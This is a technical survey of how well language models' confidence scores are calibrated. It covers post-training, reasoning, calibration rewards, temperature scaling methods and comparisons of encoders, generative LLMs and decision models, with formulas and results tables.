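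On trivia questions, only about 6% of the original model's confidence scores were between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 82% after supervised fine-tuning. An operator who wants to look up extra information whenever confidence falls below a threshold would have little control over how often this happens with the original model. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of answers that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%.

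In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Within the Qwen3 family, post-trained models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than base models, whether the confidence came from token probabilities, stated numbers or hedging words such as "probably". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for the same family, which is the clearest disagreement between studies.

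The two studies measured different things. Tao and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over the whole response, including a short explanation, rather than using only the option letter. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) finds that such scores are mostly above 0.8 whether or not the answer is right. If so, ECE mainly reflects how far accuracy falls below that level, and a more accurate model looks better calibrated. Tao and colleagues also excluded responses in the wrong format, which base models probably produce more often. Their results on stated confidence are harder to dismiss, since base models haven't been trained to follow a request for a percentage. Post-training can therefore improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence while distorting the probabilities of its answers.

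### Reasoning before the answer

A model that works through a long problem usually can't predict its final answer from the question alone, so the explanation for semantic calibration no longer applies. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that reasoned first were underconfident on maths. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a typical question reach the right answer and the rest end in different mistakes. The most common answer then has a confidence of 0.6, which is accurate for a single attempt but much too low for the most common answer, since that is right on nearly every question. The same models were well calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the subject didn't cause the underconfidence.

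After a model reasons, the probability of its final answer token tends to be too high, because the reasoning has already determined the answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning raised this probability on average in models that answer questions about images. The probability was much higher when the answer had already appeared several times in the reasoning. Longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence, which the paper cites as evidence that length does not cause the increase.

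*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues the opposite for stated confidence. In its mathematical model, the first guess fixes the answer and each further step makes the text more consistent with that guess, so confidence rises while accuracy stays the same. This conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, but real reasoning can also correct a first guess. The result on image questions doesn't settle whether confidence rises during reasoning either. Harder questions get longer responses, so confidence could be lower on long responses and still rise within each one.

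Results are mixed on whether reasoning improves the calibration of stated confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solve a problem. Solving the problem often improved calibration, but on logic problems Claude's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Rescaling the scores without changing their order could reduce the ECE but not restore the AUROC. GPT-5.4's ECE on logic problems was already 0.483 before it began solving them. Tao and colleagues, by contrast, found that Qwen3's reasoning mode consistently improved calibration on MMLU-Pro.

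A model's confidence means different things before and after it reasons. *CALIBER* (2026) defines confidence before reasoning as the chance that the model will solve the problem, and confidence after reasoning as the chance that the answer it has produced is right. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the right score before every attempt is 0.6. Afterwards, the score should be higher for the successful attempts than for the others, if anything in the reasoning distinguishes them. *CALIBER* trains the two scores separately, the score before reasoning against the success rate of a group of attempts and the score after reasoning against the result of each attempt.

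### Rewarding calibration directly

A reward for correctness alone pays the same for a right answer with a stated confidence of 60% or 99%, so, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, nothing in it discourages confident mistakes. The usual remedy is to put a proper scoring rule into the reward. One such method, RLCR, uses

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sets out. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is

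$$q - (c-q)^2 - q(1-q) = q^2 - (c-q)^2$$

This is highest at c = q, and its value there, q², grows with q. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. The separate reward for correctness is necessary because, with only the penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of zero.

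For models that choose from a fixed list, a reward can calibrate the probabilities themselves. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open-source method that samples an option a and pays $c_a - p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise, and $p_a$ is its probability. The average update is

$$\sum_a p_a\,(c_a-p_a)\,\nabla\log p_a = \sum_a (c_a-p_a)\,\nabla p_a = -\tfrac12\,\nabla\sum_a (c_a-p_a)^2$$

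so training lowers the Brier score. In the example with B and C, the average reward for B is 0.6 − p, which turns negative once p passes 0.6, and the probability settles there. Sampling is useful when the system learns only whether its chosen option was right. When the correct label is known, minimising the Brier score or NLL directly leads to the same result with less noise, and *Narrow Decision Models* uses a direct scoring rule for that reason.

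Calibration rewards can reduce accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that, in experiments on Qwen3-8B, existing methods improved calibration but produced less accurate models than standard GRPO. A likely reason is that standard GRPO applies one score to every token of a response, so a badly chosen confidence at the end also makes the model less likely to repeat the reasoning before it, even if that reasoning was sound.

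Supervised methods avoid this conflict, though they have to generalise beyond their training data. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question, using 30 sampled answers to each trivia question as the target. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly on other tasks, where they were mostly too low.

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune models with settings chosen to spread out the predictions on held-out inputs as much as possible while still fitting the training answers. They report good calibration on unfamiliar tasks for four models, chosen because alignment had left them badly calibrated. Spreading out the predictions helps only overconfident models and would make the calibration of underconfident models worse.

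## Temperature scaling for generated text

In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired an RLHF model's calibration by dividing its logits by 2.5. When the model only has to choose an option letter, temperature scaling works exactly as it does on an encoder. Longer answers are harder to calibrate because the temperature acts on one token at a time, while the user wants a confidence for the whole answer. The same formula is also used to control randomness when sampling text.

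### Calibration temperature and sampling temperature

Users can choose a sampling temperature to suit their preferences, but a calibration temperature is fitted to labelled data. Suppose a model gives answer B a probability of 0.9 and answer C a probability of 0.1. A user who wants consistent answers sets a sampling temperature of 0.5, and the model then writes B 99% of the time. An engineer finds on labelled data that answers given a probability of 0.9 are right only 75% of the time, and fits a calibration temperature of 2, which turns 0.9 into 0.75. One system can use both temperatures, writing the answer at T = 0.5 and reporting a confidence of 0.75 in B.

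Confusing the two temperatures makes the confidence score wrong. A program that reads the probabilities after applying the sampling temperature would report 0.99 here. If the confidence is the share of sampled answers that agree, the two temperatures can't be separated, because the sampling temperature affects how often the answers agree. Ten answers sampled at T = 0.5 would usually all be B. To make that share match the accuracy, the engineer has to fit the temperature used to sample the ten answers. The answer shown to the user can still come from a separate run at another temperature.

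### Tempering tokens and tempering texts

A generative model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities. Temperature scaling of whole texts would raise that product to the power β = 1/T and rescale:

$$p_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)^\beta}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\beta}$$

The sum runs over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ texts of 20 tokens, so nobody can compute it. Software instead applies the temperature to each token as the model writes it:

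$$p'_\beta(x) = \prod_t \frac{p(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})^\beta}{\sum_v p(v \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})^\beta}$$

The two formulas have the same numerator but different denominators, because the second rescales at every step by an amount that depends on the tokens already generated.

Mattei and Loureiro show how much this can matter with a model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 0, the second token is 1 with probability 0.01, and after a 1, it is 1 with probability 0.51. This table gives the entropies in nats (the unit for natural logarithms):

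| T | P(first token is 1) | Entropy of first token | Average entropy of second token | Entropy of text, tempering tokens | Entropy of text, tempering whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.693 | 0.381 | 1.074 | 1.074 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.692 | 0.361 | 1.053 | 0.898 |
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.674 | 0.403 | 1.077 | 0.024 |
| 0.05 | 0.690 | 0.619 | 0.427 | 1.046 | 0.0001 |

Cooling the model from T = 0.5 to T = 0.1 makes its texts slightly more varied. After a 0, the second token is almost certain, but after a 1 it is close to a coin toss. Cooling makes 1 the more common first token, so more texts reach the branch where the second token is uncertain. Between about T = 0.6 and T = 0.1, this outweighs the drop in entropy within each branch. (The paper's main text explains this with the two values of the first token swapped, but its appendix has the direction right.)

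Token-by-token tempering can also change which text is most probable, even though temperature scaling never changes the top option in a single choice, such as a classifier's label. At T = 1, the most probable text is 00, with a probability of 0.485, ahead of 11 with 0.260. Tempering whole texts at T = 0.1 raises the probability of 00 to 0.997, but tempering tokens at T = 0.05 lowers it to 0.310 and raises that of 11 to 0.476.

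Entropy rises by only 0.02 nats in this example, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether real language models behave this way. They cite a 2023 paper in which Shih and colleagues call the usual method "myopic" and propose a tractable approximation to tempering whole texts. In that paper's experiments, the approximation gave a better balance between quality and variety. Most work on calibration keeps the token-by-token formula and focuses on how to choose T.

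### A separate temperature for each token

The simplest way to fit T is to minimise the NLL of every token in a set of example answers. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gives too little weight to the tokens that matter. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", only the last word contains the answer. If a model is well calibrated on ordinary words and overconfident about facts, the ordinary words will keep the fitted T close to 1.

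Their method, Adaptive Temperature Scaling (ATS), adds one small trained layer to a frozen model. At each position, this layer takes the numbers from which the model computes its logits and outputs a value τ. ATS then multiplies all the logits at that position by $e^\tau$, so the temperature is $e^{-\tau}$ and the order of the candidate tokens stays the same. They train the layer on Alpaca GPT-4, a general collection of instructions with answers written by GPT-4.

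Ordinary NLL has a flaw as a training loss here. Suppose the model gives a wrong token 0.30, the right one 0.25, and nine others 0.05 each. Halving the temperature raises the right token to 0.36, which lowers the NLL, but it also raises confidence in the wrong token to 0.51. Xie and colleagues therefore use a loss that depends on whether the model's top token is right:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\log p_y & \text{if the top token is right} \\ -\dfrac{\alpha}{V}\sum_{v}\log p_v & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

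Here $y$ is the correct token, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and α sets the balance between the two cases. When the model is wrong, spreading its probability more evenly over all tokens lowers the loss.

This loss is not a proper scoring rule, and the result depends on α. Suppose the top token is right with probability q, and the rest of the probability is spread evenly over a large vocabulary. The loss is then lowest at a confidence of

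$$c = \frac{(1-\alpha)q}{(1-\alpha)q + \alpha(1-q)}$$

With α = 0.5, this equals q. With q = 0.7, it is 0.95 for α = 0.1 and 0.61 for α = 0.6. The formula is only a rough guide, because real models concentrate the remaining probability on a few plausible tokens, but the experimental results are consistent with it. On MMLU, ECE fell from 0.197 at α = 0.1 to 0.125 at α = 0.5. Raising α to 0.6 improved results slightly more on MMLU but made them worse on TriviaQA. A token also counts as right only if it matches GPT-4's text, so a good synonym counts as an error.

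Xie and colleagues tested ATS on three chat models, without training it on any of the test tasks. For free answers, the confidence is the average probability of the answer's tokens. These are the ECEs:

| Model | Test | Uncorrected | One temperature | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
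| Qwen 7B Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

ATS had a lower ECE than the single temperature every time, usually by a wide margin. But on TriviaQA with the 13-billion-parameter model, the single temperature had the better Brier score, 0.185 against 0.200.

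The comparison changes both the scaling method and the loss, because the single temperature was fitted with ordinary NLL and ATS with the new loss. When ATS also used ordinary NLL, the smaller Llama model's ECE on MMLU was 0.226, compared with 0.270 for a single temperature. The new loss reduced it to 0.125. Most of the gain in this case therefore came from the loss, and a single temperature fitted with the same loss might have produced part of it.

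Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, compared the methods more evenly and reached the opposite conclusion. They considered both losses and judged the results at the level of meaning. For each question, a model wrote ten answers, and a second model grouped those with the same meaning. The researchers then computed each group's confidence in seven ways, such as its share of the ten answers or the sum of its answers' length-adjusted probabilities.

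The study tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real search queries) and SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage. It compared a fitted temperature with two fixed temperatures common in earlier work (1 and 0.5), with ATS, and with a form of vector scaling that has two parameters for every token in the vocabulary.

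One fitted temperature generally gave the best combination of calibration error and AUROC. It improved calibration most on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On SQuAD the models were already well calibrated, and the gain was mainly in AUROC. The next table shows how well Qwen's semantic entropy (the entropy of the groups' shares) separated right answers from wrong ones:

| AUROC, Qwen2.5 7B | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Vector scaling | ATS | One fitted T |
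|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.839 | 0.843 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.746 | 0.759 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.780 |

Temperature can change AUROC here because the model writes different answers at different temperatures. The single temperature did not always give the best result. With one of the other confidence measures, ATS scored 0.759 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.747 for the single temperature. The grading was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if any of up to four responses from the top group was correct.

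Lamb and colleagues think that ATS overfits to filler words, while a single temperature has to suit the whole answer. Differences in training data may also explain the disagreement with the 2024 results. Lamb and colleagues fitted every method on short answers from the same data set as the test. Most tokens in those answers belong to the answer itself, so a single temperature fits the tokens that matter. The 2024 study fitted its temperature on long, general responses, where most tokens are filler.

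Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding*, tested temperatures for each token on a different problem. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass, which speeds up writing without changing the large model's distribution. If the large model's probabilities are p and the draft's are q, the large model accepts a proposed token with probability

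$$\sum_v \min(p_v, q_v) = 1 - \tfrac12 \sum_v |p_v - q_v|$$

Suppose the large model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the draft model gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The chance that the large model accepts a drafted token is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. A draft temperature of 0.5 changes the draft model's probabilities to 0.84 and 0.16 and raises that chance to 0.94. Draft models were generally underconfident compared with their large models, and a single temperature of 0.4 to 0.6 helped in all the main experiments.

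The researchers then looked for something better than one temperature. They calculated how many tokens each round of drafting would yield on recorded texts:

| Large model and draft model | T = 1 | One T per task | Learned T per token | Best T per token, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, EAGLE-3 | 3.07 | 3.51 | 3.51 | 4.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, DFlash | 3.63 | 4.08 | 4.11 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, DSpark | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.48 | 4.92 |

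Choosing the best temperature for every token would roughly double the gain from using a single temperature, but it requires knowing the large model's probabilities in advance. The small networks that Liu and colleagues trained to predict the temperature did no better than a single value, even with the large model's internal state from the previous round as an additional input. Giving each of the seven most likely tokens its own temperature didn't help either, in a search over 1.7 million combinations.

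The target in this study was agreement with a larger model, which may itself be wrong, so the size of the possible gain doesn't apply to confidence scores. If the target were correctness, the best temperature in hindsight would be zero for every right answer and infinite for every wrong one, regardless of what a predictor could learn. The failure of the learned predictors is more informative, because they failed even with the large model's full distribution to learn from at every token, which is far more information than one right-or-wrong label per answer.

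Learning a separate temperature for each token is therefore probably not worthwhile when labelled answers from the task are available. The case for ATS is stronger when the only training data are general conversations. Even then, a single temperature is worth trying first, fitted either with the same loss or only on the tokens that contain the answer.

### Predicting the temperature for an unlabelled task

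People often give a language model a new task for which nobody has labelled any examples. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, train a small network to predict the temperature for such a task from its questions alone. The network $\psi$ turns the language model's internal representation $\phi(x)$ of a question into a positive number, and the temperature for a task with N questions is the average:

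$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \psi(\phi(x_n))$$

Training uses many tasks that do have labels. For each task, the program computes this average, applies it to the logits, and adjusts the network to lower the NLL of the correct answers. A penalty discourages temperatures near zero and very large ones. It comes from a prior distribution that peaks at T = 1 but is wide, so the data can easily outweigh it. The program needs only the questions from the new task.

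The average follows from a statistical model in which each question gives a noisy estimate of the task's temperature with a variance of 0.01. For the 1,533 questions on professional law in MMLU, the combined estimate has a variance of 0.01/1,533, or a standard deviation of 0.003. This measures only how consistent the estimate is, and using more questions won't correct an error that the network makes across the whole subject.

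Shen and colleagues report that their method calibrates better than competing methods and adds only about 0.5% to the time needed to produce an answer. A network trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat also improved the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter version. For free text, they reduce the problem to predicting a single token, much as self-evaluation does. They also found that one temperature per data set calibrated language models better than one per question, which agrees with the results on separate temperatures for each token.

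They claim only that the method transfers to similar tasks. The network has to predict from the questions how overconfident the model will be, so it would probably miss a kind of error that none of the training tasks contained. The method also suits an operator with a batch of questions better than a chat service that receives one question at a time on any subject.

### Changing the model instead of the temperature

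The bilevel method of Jin and colleagues, CALM, starts from the same complaint that a temperature fitted on one kind of data often fails on another. CALM gives every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and constant, as in vector scaling, and uses them during fine-tuning. Call all these settings s and the model's weights θ. The method solves one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{s}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H\big(p_{s,\theta(s)}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(s) \text{ minimises the NLL of the training answers}$$

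The inner problem fits the weights to the training answers under the current settings. The outer problem picks the settings that give the highest entropy on m held-out inputs, which don't need labels. Solving both exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights. CALM avoids them by taking a few trial steps of ordinary training, measuring how much the training loss could still fall, and penalising that gap.

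A fully flexible model could cancel any multipliers and constants by changing its logits. These settings presumably matter only because real fine-tuning is too limited to do that.

Jin and colleagues compared CALM with temperature scaling and with calibration-aware fine-tuning, a 2025 method that adds a calibration objective to the fine-tuning loss. They ran all the tests on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three similar sets. "Other data" means the method used Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and "same kind" means it used other multiple-choice questions from the same sets.

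| ECE | Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | Vicuna-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.335 |
| Temperature scaling, other data | 0.251 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.274 |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning, other data | 0.171 | 0.175 | 0.181 | 0.204 |
| CALM, other data | 0.105 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.082 |
| Temperature scaling, same kind | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
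| Calibration-aware fine-tuning, same kind | 0.241 | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.245 |
| CALM, same kind | 0.175 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.253 |

A temperature fitted on general instructions worsened calibration for two of the four models. CALM had the lowest ECE for three models on the other two-way comparison, but it lowered accuracy for some of them, which temperature scaling cannot do because it leaves the chosen option unchanged. Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. The results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably in a repeat with three random seeds, so their margins are less certain.

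On questions of the same kind, plain temperature scaling beat both fine-tuning methods for every model. Calibration-aware fine-tuning raised accuracy on these questions, to 67.2% for Mistral, but left the model badly overconfident. These figures come from a paper that promotes a competing method, so they are weak evidence about how well calibration-aware fine-tuning can work in its intended setting.

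The ablations show that raising entropy isn't enough by itself. When Jin and colleagues replaced the two-level problem with a fixed entropy bonus, Mistral's accuracy fell to 44.2%. When they alternated between the two objectives without linking them, it fell to 25.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Sharing a single multiplier across the vocabulary left Mistral's ECE at 0.314.

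They also trained models with each method on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested them on free-form answers to TriviaQA. CALM's calibration error on meanings averaged 0.067, compared with 0.085 for the original models and 0.111 for calibration-aware fine-tuning with its best settings. Label smoothing failed, with an error of 1.0 on one model. The results do not include temperature scaling, which would have needed the least compute of the alternatives.

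### Sampling from a stated distribution

A user may also want a model's answers to follow a particular random distribution, as when asking for a random number or a random city. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" for how closely the frequencies of such outputs match the intended distribution. If a prompt asks for the roll of a loaded die that shows six half the time, a calibrated model answers "6" in half of its replies. This 0.5 is not a confidence score, because no single reply is right or wrong. Checking it requires no labelled answers, since the prompt gives the target frequency.

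The study tested 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a distribution's name and parameters and an instruction to give exactly one number. Each model answered every prompt 1,000 times. The error is the average distance between the sorted answers and the values the distribution would produce, divided by the width of the distribution's middle 90%.

Baldelli and colleagues first tried seven sampling temperatures from 0.5 to 5. For Qwen3-14B, the error fell from 0.246 at T = 1 to 0.209 at T = 3, but at T = 3 no model gave a valid number in more than 30% of its replies. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, including tokens that don't belong in a number. It also can't change how the tokens rank by probability at any step, so if the model gives "3" a higher probability than "6" for the loaded die, no temperature makes "6" the more common answer.

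Fine-tuning can change that order. For one version, the researchers listed the permitted numbers and calculated the correct probability for each next token. If 10, 12 and 20 should have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is a token, the first token should be "1" half the time. After "1", the next token should be "0" with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and "2" with probability 0.6. The other version trained on numbers drawn from the distribution, with ordinary NLL. Both versions used 24 families of distributions, and the main test used 12 others.

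The two versions reduced Qwen3-14B's error to 0.097 and 0.116. Choosing the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results gave 0.133. Even with this unrealistic advantage, the error was higher than with either version on ten of the twelve models. The exceptions were the smallest Qwen and smallest Gemma models, and the smallest Qwen model rarely gave a valid number before fine-tuning.

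After the training, most models also gave more varied answers to requests in ordinary language, such as naming a random animal. However, the training often made models worse at arithmetic. GPT-OSS-20B solved 62% of a small set of school maths problems before the training and 2 or 3% afterwards, although Qwen3-14B improved slightly. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that practising short answers without any reasoning caused the losses. They did not test whether the training better calibrates confidence in factual answers, and a model could learn to simulate a fair die while remaining just as overconfident about facts.

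## Encoders, generative models and decision models on the same tasks

There is no good evidence yet that the encoder design itself produces better calibrated scores. RoBERTa was far better calibrated on SNLI than Llama 3.1 8B was on MMLU, but the tasks differ, and RoBERTa had trained on labelled examples of its task. Three studies from 2026 tested encoders and generative models on the same texts. Encoders had lower calibration error in two and higher error in the third. Most of these differences seem to come from training and from the lack of recalibration.

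### What a fair comparison needs

Training on the task matters most because it raises accuracy, which by itself lowers ECE when a model is overconfident. A comparison between a fine-tuned encoder and a prompted LLM may therefore measure little more than the benefit of labelled examples.

Differences in model size can also make comparisons misleading, because size affects accuracy and calibration within both families. Whether BioMistral or Mistral-7B-Instruct looked better calibrated depended on the scoring rule.

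Both models need recalibration. Anyone with enough labelled texts to fine-tune an encoder also has enough to fit a temperature for an LLM. If the gap in ECE disappears after scaling, the models differed mainly in how extreme their scores were, which a single temperature corrects.

### Trained encoders against prompted models

Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, tested models on reports of PET/CT scans, which doctors use to follow cancers. Each report has a long findings section and a short conclusion, and the models had to detect conclusions that contradict the findings. The researchers collected 30,633 reports from Oxford hospitals and created errors in the conclusions by swapping left and right, changing the body site or the severity, reversing whether the patient had signs of disease, or pasting in another patient's conclusion. The test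 set has 3,000 original reports and 8,500 altered copies.

They trained four BERT models from random weights on about 25,000 of these reports, first to restore hidden words and finally to detect errors from the same generator. Three LLMs received only a prompt with a few solved examples. Their score is the probability of the token "true" or "false" in the reply. The error rates for the LLMs in this table follow from the published detection and false-alarm rates for that prompt:

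| Model | Parameters | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 4 layers | 6 million | 0.315 | 0.165 |
| BERT, 6 layers | 15 million | 0.054 | 0.027 to 0.033 |
| BERT, 8 layers | 31 million | 0.053 | 0.027 to 0.033 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 94 million | 0.041 | 0.027 to 0.033 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 0.186 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 0.194 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 0.313 | 0.185 |

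Between 80% and 98% of each model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, except for the four-layer BERT, where 39% were. ECE therefore mainly measured how often near-certain answers were right, and the number of bins made little difference.

If a model were certain of every answer, its ECE would equal its error rate. The ratio of ECE to error rate is between 0.5 and 0.8 for the three larger BERT models, and ranges from 0.46 (Qwen) to 0.71 (Llama) for the LLMs. The larger BERT models therefore have a low ECE mostly because they make few mistakes. Their scores were still more reliable on this test, but that is weak evidence that they would be better calibrated than the LLMs at equal accuracy.

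The prompt also put Gemma at a disadvantage. With another prompt, which described typical errors but gave no solved examples, Gemma's error rate was 0.174. Even if Gemma had assigned probability 1 to every answer, its ECE would have equaled that error rate, which is lower than the 0.185 in the table. Asking the LLMs to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5 did not help, because more than 99% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

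An encoder trained on the task can still be badly calibrated, as the four-layer BERT was. It detected only 11% of the left–right errors, about the same as its false-alarm rate of 9%. Part of its ECE may arise because half of the training reports contained an error, compared with 74% of the test reports. If reports with errors otherwise look the same in both sets, and so do reports without errors, the correct log-odds on the test set are higher by log(8,500/3,000) = 1.04, and a score of 0.50 should be 0.74. This correction hardly changes scores near 0 or 1, so it matters mainly for models with many scores in the middle.

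In a hospital, the shift would be in the other direction. Warr and colleagues cite an estimate that 3 to 5% of radiological interpretations contain a diagnostic error. Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports contain an error, and the 12-layer BERT detects these errors as well as it detects artificial ones. It would flag 39 of them, along with about 76 of the 960 correct reports, so about a third of its warnings would be right. Many of the warnings would still have scores near 1. An operator would need to refit the scores on reports with a realistic share of errors, using a method with an intercept, such as Platt scaling.

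The researchers also made a fairer comparison of accuracy by fine-tuning Llama on the same task. Its balanced accuracy (which gives correct and altered reports equal weight) rose from 84.0% to 94.4%, the same as that of the six-layer BERT. However, they report calibration only for the prompted LLMs. They did not recalibrate any model, and they mention temperature scaling as future work. Training on the task can also improve a generative model's calibration, as it did for Qwen3-4B in the experiment by Xie, Liu and Yao.

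### When several labels apply

In the study by Henning and colleagues, encoders also did better at classifying news articles that can have several topics. This result depends on how they measured calibration, since ordinary ECE works badly on such tasks.

When there are many labels, the probability of the whole set is too small to be useful. With the 8,930 medical codes in Henning and colleagues' other data set, a classifier that gave every correct yes/no decision a probability of 0.99 would give the full correct set a probability of about $10^{-39}$. The alternative is to check each label's probability, but pooling all the labels in the same bins can hide errors, because overconfidence about one topic cancels underconfidence about another. Henning and colleagues therefore compute a separate error for each label.

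Most labels are rarely correct, which is still a problem. Suppose a classifier assigns the topic "shipping" to 20 of 1,000 articles with a confidence of 0.9, and 12 of those 20 are right. It gives the other 980 articles an accurate probability of 0.01. A user who sees "shipping, 0.9" should treat the probability as 0.6. Ordinary ECE is only 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, because the 20 positive predictions are 2% of the total. Using ten bins with equal numbers of articles doesn't help, because the top bin would mix the 20 positive predictions with 80 negative ones.

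Their scheme works as follows:

1. Separate the predictions for a label into positive ones, with a probability of at least 0.5, and negative ones.
2. Sort each group and divide it into five bins with about the same number of predictions.
3. If one group is too small for five bins of at least five predictions, use fewer bins.
4. Average the gaps between probability and frequency over all the bins, giving each bin the same weight.
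5. Average the results over the labels.

In the example, the 20 positive predictions fill four bins, and the negative predictions fill another four. If the gap is 0.30 in each positive bin and 0 in each negative bin, the error is (4 × 0.30 + 4 × 0)/8 = 0.15. On the news articles, 22% of the scheme's bins held ten or fewer predictions, compared with 73% of equal-width bins.

Calibration estimates are unreliable for bins with few predictions. Even when a model is well calibrated, a bin of five predictions at a confidence of 0.9 has an average gap of about 0.12 between confidence and accuracy from chance alone. Rare labels often have bins this small, so they can look badly calibrated when they are not.

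With this measure, the researchers compared fine-tuned models with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. For each article, they retrieved similar training articles and added them, with their topics, to the LLM's prompt. These examples raised macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every label equal weight, by around 20 points and improved calibration. The BERT-based models were still better calibrated than both LLMs, and than HiDEC, a specialised encoder-decoder model that generates topics from general to specific. On the full test set, BERT trained with focal loss had a calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.076 for the best version of HiDEC.

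This comparison favours BERT because it was trained on more than 18,000 labelled articles, while the LLMs were given only the examples in their prompts. The LLM comparison used 5,000 test articles, in which a rare topic occurs roughly ten times on average, so the results for rare topics are very noisy.

The scoring rule is a further problem, because one of the two methods uses the probability of the first token of each topic that the LLM writes. Suppose the LLM would always list both "shipping" and "insurance" and is equally likely to write either one first. The first topic in its list then has a token probability of 0.5, although the LLM would always include it. Henning and colleagues also tried verbalised confidence, which avoids this problem but depends on how well the model can state its confidence as a number. They call calibration of LLMs on multi-label tasks an open challenge.

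### Decision models

Like an encoder, a decision model returns a probability for every option on a closed list. It can also handle a new question without training on it, as a prompted LLM can, because each request includes the question and the options.

OpenAI released its Decisions API in beta on 6 October 2026 and made it generally available on 22 October. Both versions run on GPT-6 Luna, and one request can contain up to 400 questions about text or images. In the announcements, OpenAI promises "typed answers 10x faster than the Responses API", its interface for generated text, but does not mention probabilities.

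Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, tested this service and two others:

| System | Provider | Underlying model | How it computes probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | TypeSafe AI | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| OpenAI Decisions | OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | undocumented |
| Strands Decider 2B | Strands Agents | Qwen3.5-2B-Base with a LoRA adapter | a small trained output layer |

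According to Piccolo and colleagues, users can read a decision model's scores directly as confidence values. The providers also promise fast answers that depend little on how the question is worded. The format guarantees only that each option gets a number. The two closed services may just do label scoring behind a convenient interface, and outsiders can't check. Strands Decider's weights are open, but the training data for its output layer are undocumented.

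### Ten sets of emotional texts

The systems had to decide whether a social media text expressed joy, sadness, anger or fear. The ten data sets cover English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, with 12,633 test texts in total. Each decision model and LLM classified every text four times, with different wordings of the question and different orders of the options. None of these models had been trained on the data sets.

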